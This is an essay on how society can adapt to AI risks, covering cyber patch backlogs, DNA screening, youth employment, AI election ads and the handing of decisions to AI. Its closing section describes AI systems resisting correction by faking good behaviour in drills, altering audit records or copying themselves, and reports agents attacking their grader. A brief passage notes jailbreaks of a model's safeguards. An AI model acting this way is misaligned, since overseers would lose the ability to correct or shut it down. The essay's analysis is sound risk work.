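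Governments can also promise to buy a defence that nobody has developed yet, offer tax credits, or make security a condition of public contracts. Insurers can charge less to customers who install good defences. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once, so a single attack on thousands of them could cost more than an insurer can pay. The government would then probably have to cover the rest.

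Developers profit from the capabilities but currently bear only part of the risks, which is a good reason to make them contribute. Most of their contributions so far have been voluntary. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Humanity AI (2026), a philanthropic initiative, funds community projects instead.

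| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Up to £4 million | Seed grants for protecting societal systems | Awarded |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact | Announced |
| Humanity AI | $10 million | Community projects in education, work and culture | Call opened in September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | AI resilience | Grants being finalised in 2026 |
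| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support for cyber defenders | Announced in September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | AI resilience and medical research | Long-term pledge |

These sums are not directly comparable. The $1 billion from OpenAI is largely access to its own products, which a utility cannot spend on engineers or new pumps. The foundation's $25 billion also covers research into diseases. When it made the pledge, the foundation did not say how quickly it would pay, according to Newsday. Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the foundation promised $1 billion in grants in March. Zaremba expects it to spend more than that across all its programmes over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

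Bengio and colleagues put private investment in generative AI in 2024 at $33.9 billion. The foundation's first resilience grants come to about 0.4% of that. The grants may still be enough, since some defences are cheap, but nobody has shown that they are.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that society speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this d/acc, where the *d* stands for "defensive", among other things. It appeals to people who dislike slowing AI down, because it changes which technologies arrive first without holding back the whole field.

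Developers have adopted part of the idea. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) describes a programme of "defensive acceleration" that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends shifting the balance towards defence, often by using AI systems that specialise in it.

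The strategy works only if defenders use their head start to put protections in place before attackers catch up. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI similarly asks whether democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. The technology must also help defenders more than attackers once both have it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

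How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. Suppose they get a tool for finding flaws six months before attackers do. A bank that repairs 20% of its remaining flaws each month will have 26% left when the attackers get the tool, while a water utility that repairs 5% a month will have 74% left. If the utility's problem is a shortage of engineers, a better tool won't help it much.

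### How adaptation goes wrong

This inequality is one of the most likely failures. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cybersecurity. Zaremba expects them to adopt AI defences more slowly than large companies. OpenAI offers verified US government bodies its standard defensive access at half price, but a town with no security budget may still be unable to afford it. Attackers can then target those still unprotected.

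Another failure is waiting for harm before acting. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. Teams used this support to find and repair flaws without interrupting the water supply. A much larger programme for utilities that had not been attacked came later. This order is common because an attack makes it easier to persuade people to pay.

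A plan can also receive too little money to be carried out. In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to Semafor. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, which may pay for a useful trial, but someone else will have to fund putting the work into practice.

Companies may also use adaptation as an excuse for weaker safeguards. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who have to live with it. The paper adapts Gandhi and colleagues' framework to assess companies and applies it to Microsoft's public documents. A company makes society more vulnerable when more essential services come to depend on its AI agents, but it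 can also build tools that help users notice and recover from failures. Public documents cannot show how well those tools work in practice.

There is a serious argument for relying less on control of the technology. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers making good use of the time before a capability spreads more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention adds that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those weapons depend on a scarce material. But neither argument is a reason for a developer to remove a safeguard that works. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI at the source. If a defence takes seven months to install, society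 depends on those efforts in the meantime.

### Harms that leave no time

Some harms begin before the cycle can start. Outsiders had no warning of the Hugging Face attack from a public release. Stolen weights or a sudden acceleration in AI research could also leave too little time to put a defence in place if nobody has started work on it.

Other harms leave some time to respond but become permanent if nobody stops them early. Bernardi and colleagues worry about political instability after a sudden loss of jobs, for example. A cycle of learning from incidents cannot protect against a catastrophe that kills everyone the first time, and it would teach people about an engineered pandemic only after it had done great harm.

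The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen. Backups, trained emergency staff and regular drills can still help, because they are useful against many kinds of attack. They cannot protect people from a system that can defeat every available defence, so developers and governments have to act before such a system exists or while they can still contain it.

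## Adapting to cyberattacks and biological threats

In both cybersecurity and biology, the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders. A developer that withholds a model from the public can give selected defenders a head start, but those defenders can protect most software much faster than they can protect people.

### From a software flaw to its repair

To remove a flaw from a widely used program, someone has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then write and release a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it.

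AI has mainly sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count for all of 2025 came to 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the vulnerabilities now being recorded to AI. Epoch AI points out that such figures leave out flaws that people have found but not disclosed.

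VulnCheck finds that attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Since the number of recorded flaws has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many, roughly 1,400 so far this year. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google's much narrower count has also risen, with 141 exploited flaws from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025.

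Some large companies are releasing patches much faster than before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other programs depend on, and they have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such software.

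| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Anthropic considers human review the bottleneck, and outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws. But there are also only 17% as many patches as reports that maintainers have acknowledged, so skipping the review just gives maintainers more to do. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service called OSS Scanner, which since October has sent unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them.

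The results for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, were poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports, of which the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms' 94% confirmation rate therefore may not hold for unreviewed reports. For volunteer-run software, the slowest step measured so far is probably the repair.

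The dashboard does not track the installation of patches, which can take even longer. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning flaws into working attacks, and think AI may be helping attackers study patches and disclosures. In one case, a group exploited a flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week.

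Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports a similar trend for 2025, when the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. An organisation that takes months to install a patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

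### How long the repairs would take

On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. By 2 November, 164 days later, maintainers had patched another 532, or about 99 a month. At that rate, patching the flaws already reported would take:

(5,087 − 629) ÷ 99 = 45 months

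This assumes no new reports, but the number of reports grew by about 650 a month, more than six times as fast as the number of patches.

The 629 patched flaws are a better measure of repairs than VulnCheck's count of 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. By VulnCheck's count, only 15 fixes were new since early September, and at that pace the other 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers would take almost 50 years to fix (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

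VulnCheck also seems to misread a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.

Anthropic reports that outsiders are more often rediscovering the software flaws it finds. From January 2027, it will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will agree on a separate schedule where a quick repair is impossible, for example in some critical infrastructure.

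Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is far too little time to clear this backlog of reported flaws. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the time available is shrinking. Even if no more flaws were reported, maintainers would have to work nine times as fast to patch them all in five months.

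Maintainers may not need to patch everything. If attackers used only 1.4% of the 4,458 unpatched flaws, about 60 would matter, fewer than maintainers now patch in a month. Nobody can identify exactly those 60 in advance, and the share may rise as models make attacks cheaper to build. Still, better priorities could save much more time than a slightly longer restriction. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities based on which flaws attackers use, which systems are exposed and what a break-in would cost.

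AI is not yet very good at judging the severity of software vulnerabilities. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source maintainers, although the flaws may not have been equally serious. Paying more people to maintain open-source software could therefore do more good than sending volunteers more reports.

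### Did the head start work?

Project Glasswing's head start lasted a little under five months. It began in April 2026 and ended when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model similar to Mythos Preview. In mid-August, Z.ai had said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

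GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak when its weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

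The clearest success of early access was in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Browsers usually update themselves, so most users probably had these fixes well before GLM-5.3 appeared. Other partners also found hundreds of serious flaws each, but outsiders generally cannot see how many they fixed in their own products.

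The results for open-source software are weaker. If maintainers released patches at a steady rate between May and November, they had released about 400 by the end of August. They had received 1,596 reports by May, so they had patched at most about a quarter of the reported flaws. Some of those repairs would have happened without Anthropic. VulnCheck found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and in one case another company, AISLE, had already found the flaw and supplied a fix.

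To show that early access worked, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They could compare break-ins at the first partners with break-ins at similar organisations that joined later or never got access. An easier test would be to have GLM-5.3 attack the April and September versions of the partners' software. If many attacks worked only on the April version, the partners had used the head start to fix flaws that attackers could have exploited. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

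The available evidence is indirect. VulnCheck tracked 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a similarly low share for AI-discovered flaws in July. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers may also have exploited so few flaws because defenders repaired them in time.

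Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is at most mildly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and investigators often cannot tell which tools an intruder used. According to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, there had been major cyberattacks and outages in the United States and elsewhere by late November.

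The quick arrival of GLM-5.3 supports Toner's doubts that the spread of such capabilities can be stopped. An article in Lawfare calls trying to stop it "an unwinnable battle". But Mozilla used the head start to remove flaws that attackers might otherwise have found.

### Proving that flaws are absent

Fixing software flaws one at a time never ends, because people keep writing software with new flaws. Matthews reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and that many were still unpatched.

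Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. An engineer states a property precisely, for example that a program never uses memory it should not touch. A person or an AI model then writes a mathematical proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks every step. The checker rejects any mistake in the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

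Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude sometimes had to repair bugs before it could prove these properties. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

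Each proof covers only the property and conditions that the engineer stated. Claude proved that test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it does not rule out other mistakes, such as letting the wrong person log in. Users also have to install the verified version, and attackers can still get passwords by phishing employees.

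Far more than 123 libraries also need protection, since Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 open-source projects. But a proof has an advantage over a patch, because within the proof's limits no flaws remain for a more capable model to find. Defenders with early access to a model could use it both to search for flaws and to verify the most exposed code.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who used AI to design a dangerous biological sequence would still have to make it. Most laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, so governments and industry can try to stop the harm at this step. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each sequence with known dangerous organisms and toxins and checking who the customer is, then investigate anything suspicious before making the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily agreed to do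 this.

Screening software mostly recognises dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether it still works on proteins redesigned by AI. They used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding sequences through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

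The weakest tool missed more than three quarters of the redesigned sequences. Before publishing the study, the researchers privately told the tools' makers and helped develop a patch. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their original function. The improvement is smaller than it looks from these two figures, because the first is for the worst tool on all the variants and the second is an average across the tools on only the most worrying ones. It is also unclear how many of the remaining 3% would be harmful.

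The researchers handled the problem much as a security team handles a software flaw. This approach worked partly because only a few companies had to patch their software. The researchers also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper, and other scientists have to apply to an independent organisation to see it.

But a patch has no effect at a supplier that does not screen. At the end of 2025, no law in the United States, the EU or the UK required every supplier to screen.

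| Place | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework tied federal research funding to buying from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. |
| EU | The European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it can bind anyone. |
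| UK | The government published screening guidance in October 2024. Suppliers can choose whether to follow it. |

Voluntary screening of DNA orders puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, since they pay for the checks and may lose customers to faster or cheaper competitors. A legal duty to screen would remove this disadvantage within one market, but suppliers abroad could still sell without screening. The law would also have to cover the makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves. Even then, screening would be only one layer of defence, because it cannot stop someone who already has a dangerous organism.

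### If a dangerous disease spreads

The first patients with a new disease may seem to have flu, so doctors can take weeks to notice the outbreak. Laboratories can shorten this delay by regularly analysing the genetic material in wastewater and in samples from travellers. If infections double every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days earlier means only an eighth as many people have caught the disease when the response begins. Officials lose this gain if they then wait 12 days for more certainty.

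Protective equipment is most useful in this early period, because a good respirator filters the air whatever the pathogen is. Such equipment can keep hospitals, power stations and food suppliers running until there is a vaccine. Many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020, so governments need to buy and store equipment before an emergency. Reusable respirators make this easier because a worker can use the same one for months.

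Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine 326 days later. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to cut this to 100 days. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a vaccine developed that quickly could have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, even with manufacturing and delivery no faster than they were.

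Better AI models alone will not achieve this. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, then spent most of 2020 on trials and manufacturing. By the end of 2021, only about half the world's people had received a full initial course of vaccine. For both vaccines and software flaws, AI helps most with a step that is already fast. People still have to test the remedy and get it to everyone who needs it.

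### How long to withhold each capability

| Step | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Sometimes hours with a capable model | Days to weeks after people fall ill |
| Make the remedy | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 326 days for the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, with a target of 100 |
| Deliver it | Days for browsers and phones, months or longer for some industrial equipment | About a year to reach half the world's people |
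| Undo the damage | Often possible with backups | Impossible for people who die |

The two-week figure comes from Anthropic's May update. It presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, so it makes software repair look faster than it is.

The length of a restriction matters differently for cyberattacks and biological threats, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that every two weeks, half of the browser users who still lack a security update install it. After eight weeks, only about 6% are still exposed, and another month of restriction protects very few more people. If a factory for protective equipment takes three years to build, a restriction of eight weeks or even a year ends long before the factory opens.

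Restricting access to a model for two or three months would give software developers time to fix the worst flaws and let most self-updating products install the patches. After that, each extra month protects fewer people, while defenders outside the programme still lack the model. The model's developer could then release it with filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Hospitals and water companies with old equipment need more time than a restriction can provide, so they have to rely on protections that work even if a flaw remains, such as disconnecting critical machines from the internet. Anthropic also recommends secure default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs, because these do not depend on any one patch arriving in time.

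A head start lets defenders patch software before anyone attacks it, but it helps much less against a new pathogen because they cannot vaccinate people against a disease that nobody has identified. Defences must already be in place when the attack comes, so a developer should tie the release of a dangerous biological capability to those defences instead of a date. Reasonable conditions would include compulsory screening by the main DNA suppliers, working disease surveillance and enough respirators for essential workers.

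Meeting these conditions would probably take years. In the meantime, vetted scientists could use the model for vaccines and other medical research. Biological defences are generally slow to improve, but screening software can be updated like a browser. A short restriction can therefore be useful if the only weakness is in that software.

Open-weight developers may reproduce the capability long before then, so the case is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity for removing dangerous material from training data and for government limits on publishing weights.

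## Adapting to job losses, synthetic media and reliance on AI

A filter should not stop a law firm from using a model to draft contracts instead of hiring a junior lawyer, but if thousands of firms do this, many young lawyers may never get a first job. Vetting customers does not help either, because the firms are honest customers. Elections and public institutions face similar problems, since most individual uses of AI are legitimate but can cause harm together.

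### Are young people losing work to AI?

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used the records of the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

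1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

About half of this gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose. Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

The study does not prove that AI is the cause. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the results by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, notes that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger than in national surveys. Some of the gap also emerged before generative AI. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

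In *Generative AI*, a study for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues looked at permanent contracts instead of total employment. The table compares their figures, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, with the American ones.

| Change since November 2022 | Most exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: new permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
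| France: permanent contracts that ended, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

French hiring fell sharply, but young people in exposed jobs also left them less often. If a firm replaces everyone who leaves, and departures fall from 20 a year to 15, it hires a quarter fewer people while its number of employees stays the same. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Even so, the fall in hiring leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

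Swedish researchers compared employment among young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same employer, which removes the effect of a firm doing badly overall. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports a relative fall of 6.5% in the more exposed jobs by June 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment in an earlier version of their study and found a 13% fall by about the same date, though they now consider such estimates sensitive to the choice of method. The Swedish team attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

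Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Head Topics adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In France, it fell in these jobs too, but much further in exposed jobs. A weak economy can therefore explain part of the decline, but AI may also have contributed.

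The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the shortfall. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed path. If growth would have slowed by half a percentage point a year after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be about 0.4 million.

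Together, these studies suggest that young people in several countries are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, and that AI is probably part of the reason. They do not show mass unemployment. The effects could become broader, since French firms in a central bank survey by Genre and Parpais expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years.

### Retraining, income support or a tax on AI

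Much existing support is for people who lose a job, so it does not reach those who have never had one. In the United States, for example, unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so a graduate looking for a first job usually does not qualify.

Retraining moves workers from shrinking occupations into growing ones. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million Americans may need to make such a move over the next decade. But *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential.

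Past training programmes have had mixed results. Fortson and colleagues (2017) ran a large trial of US federal job services and found no clear evidence that access to funded training had raised earnings after 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for a particular industry have done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz and colleagues report earnings gains of more than a tenth. Even good training is of little use if AI takes over the new occupation too, or if employers want experience that only a first job can provide. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck warned that AI may also reduce what people learn in the entry-level jobs that remain.

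Income support protects people whether or not retraining works. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked only one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. Paying the same amount to 1.5 million people would cost $18 billion a year. But nobody can identify the people companies would have hired without AI, so a government would have to spend more to support a much larger group.

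Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, objects that cash does not replace work. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in fields such as care and education. He argues that people can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for workers.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes directly slowing the replacement of workers. A government would tax the use of AI systems above a capability threshold, at a rate that rises with capability. The essay assumes that stronger systems are more likely to replace workers and weaker ones to assist them, so a flat tax on all AI output would also penalise the systems more likely to assist. The tax would raise money when revenue from wage taxes might be falling, and the government could spend it on retraining or on jobs like those Sperling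 proposes.

The assumption may be wrong, so the essay makes the tax conditional on what happens in the labour market. If job losses depend on how much AI is used rather than how capable it is, a flat tax is better. If even strong systems do not replace workers, no tax is needed. Regulators would also have trouble ranking systems by capability, because the computing power used per request is only a rough guide to it.

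Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a task costs $30 when a worker does it, $10 with a frontier model and $12 with an open-weight model that the company runs itself. The tax would have to exceed $20 to make the worker cheaper than the frontier model. But a tax above $2 would make the company switch to the open-weight model, and the worker would still lose the job. The tax can work only while frontier models do valuable work that open-weight models cannot, and that advantage may last only months.

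For now, the evidence best supports helping young people into first jobs, for instance by subsidising apprenticeships in occupations exposed to AI. A deployment tax is more useful as a measure to prepare in case AI starts replacing workers faster. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the overall effect on jobs as still uncertain but recommends public support for workers who have to change occupation.

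### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, up from about $60,000 in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the advertisements.

Many uses of AI in political advertisements were harmless, such as AI images in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share is probably higher, because researchers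 are more likely to miss unlabelled AI videos. These figures do not measure how many voters the advertisements misled.

Disclosure rules give campaigns an incentive to hide their use of AI. In a 2024 experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, viewers thought less of a candidate whose advertisement had an AI label. Unless someone enforces the rules, campaigns that label their AI advertisements are therefore at a disadvantage to those that don't.

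AI labels can also make people doubt true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false. Labelling it as false had three times the effect. Labelling how a video was made is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether it is accurate.

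Provenance marks record where a file came from and how people have edited it. They are most useful for proving that a recording is genuine, since someone making a fake can leave the mark out. They also depend on platforms displaying them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users it was not real, and they had to open the description to see this.

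General warnings about deepfakes can do harm. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings did not help people recognise manipulated videos but made them more likely to think real ones were fake. This adds to what Bernardi and colleagues call the "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated. Public campaigns should therefore teach people how to confirm that a video is real, not only tell them to be suspicious.

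If deception may have changed an election result, Bernardi and colleagues suggest a transparent investigation and, in extreme cases, a new election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 over an alleged online influence campaign, and voters had to wait until May 2025 for the new election. Annulling an election is so disruptive that courts need strong evidence to do it, and they will rarely have that evidence within days of a vote.

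### Handing decisions to AI

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to the gradual loss of control as institutions hand one decision after another to AI. They suggest that AI could eventually replace company directors, government policymakers and military commanders. They count the loss of effective oversight as the initial harm, even if no decision has yet gone badly.

AI can make better decisions than people on average and still increase the risk of widespread failure. In an invented example, 100 hospitals face the same unfamiliar emergency, and doctors at each would choose the wrong treatment 5% of the time, independently of one another. If every hospital instead followed the same model, which chose wrongly only 2% of the time, the expected number of failures would fall from five to two, but this would create a 2% chance that all 100 hospitals fail at once. Bernardi and colleagues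 also worry that AI could escalate military conflicts and that people could lose the ability to manage without it.

The first suggestion is to keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as a new drug has to pass trials. Where institutions use AI, the law could require human approval for some decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Auditors could check other decisions before anyone acts on them, and separate teams could test the auditors by trying to fool them. If an AI decision-maker still caused harm, an agency could remove it from its role, similar to how competition authorities intervene against companies.

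### Keeping a way back

Being able to withdraw an AI system is of little use if nobody can do its work, and skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Hospitals could reduce the risk by having doctors regularly work without AI, as airlines have pilots practise in simulators.

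An institution also needs a procedure for working without the AI system. After a cyberattack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro was able to switch some plants to manual operation because its staff still knew how to run them that way. A benefits office could test its own procedure by turning off its AI for a day without warning. If the office normally handles 1,000 cases a day and its staff manage 100 without the AI, it needs to decide in advance which cases come first, or keep more staff.

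Human approval can also become a formality. An official who has to review 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may have to justify only the rejections. To exercise real authority, the official needs enough time, information from outside the system and the right to reject a recommendation without being punished for the delay. Regulators could track how often officials overrule the AI, and insert some deliberately wrong recommendations to test whether officials catch them.

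All of this costs money, and an institution that skips it looks more efficient until something goes wrong. Competition therefore pushes companies to give up their fallback, which is a good reason to require one by law in essential services.

### When the system resists correction

These measures depend on the AI not working against them. A system that resists correction might behave well during a drill, alter the records that auditors rely on or copy itself elsewhere before anyone turns it off. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to break into the program that graded them, so the concern is not purely theoretical. AI auditors may not help if they share the system's faults.

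Bernardi and colleagues also list investment in making AI act as people wish even where people cannot supervise it. This would solve the problem, but it is a technical mitigation that developers do not yet know how to carry out reliably. Because it depends on alignment, society cannot use it to adapt to AI that is not aligned.

Dependence on a dangerous AI system can protect it even if the system does nothing to resist shutdown. If hospitals and banks cannot function without it, a government may hesitate to shut it down when the evidence of danger is uncertain, and the system takes on more responsibility with each month of delay.

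Adaptation is therefore a reasonable main response for systems that people can still turn off and replace. If a developer cannot show that people will keep that ability, the response has to come earlier. The developer can keep the system out of essential services and limit its own use of it, but if the system could escape those limits, the developer has a reason to delay building it. Fallback procedures are still worth having for today's models because they make it much easier to withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble.
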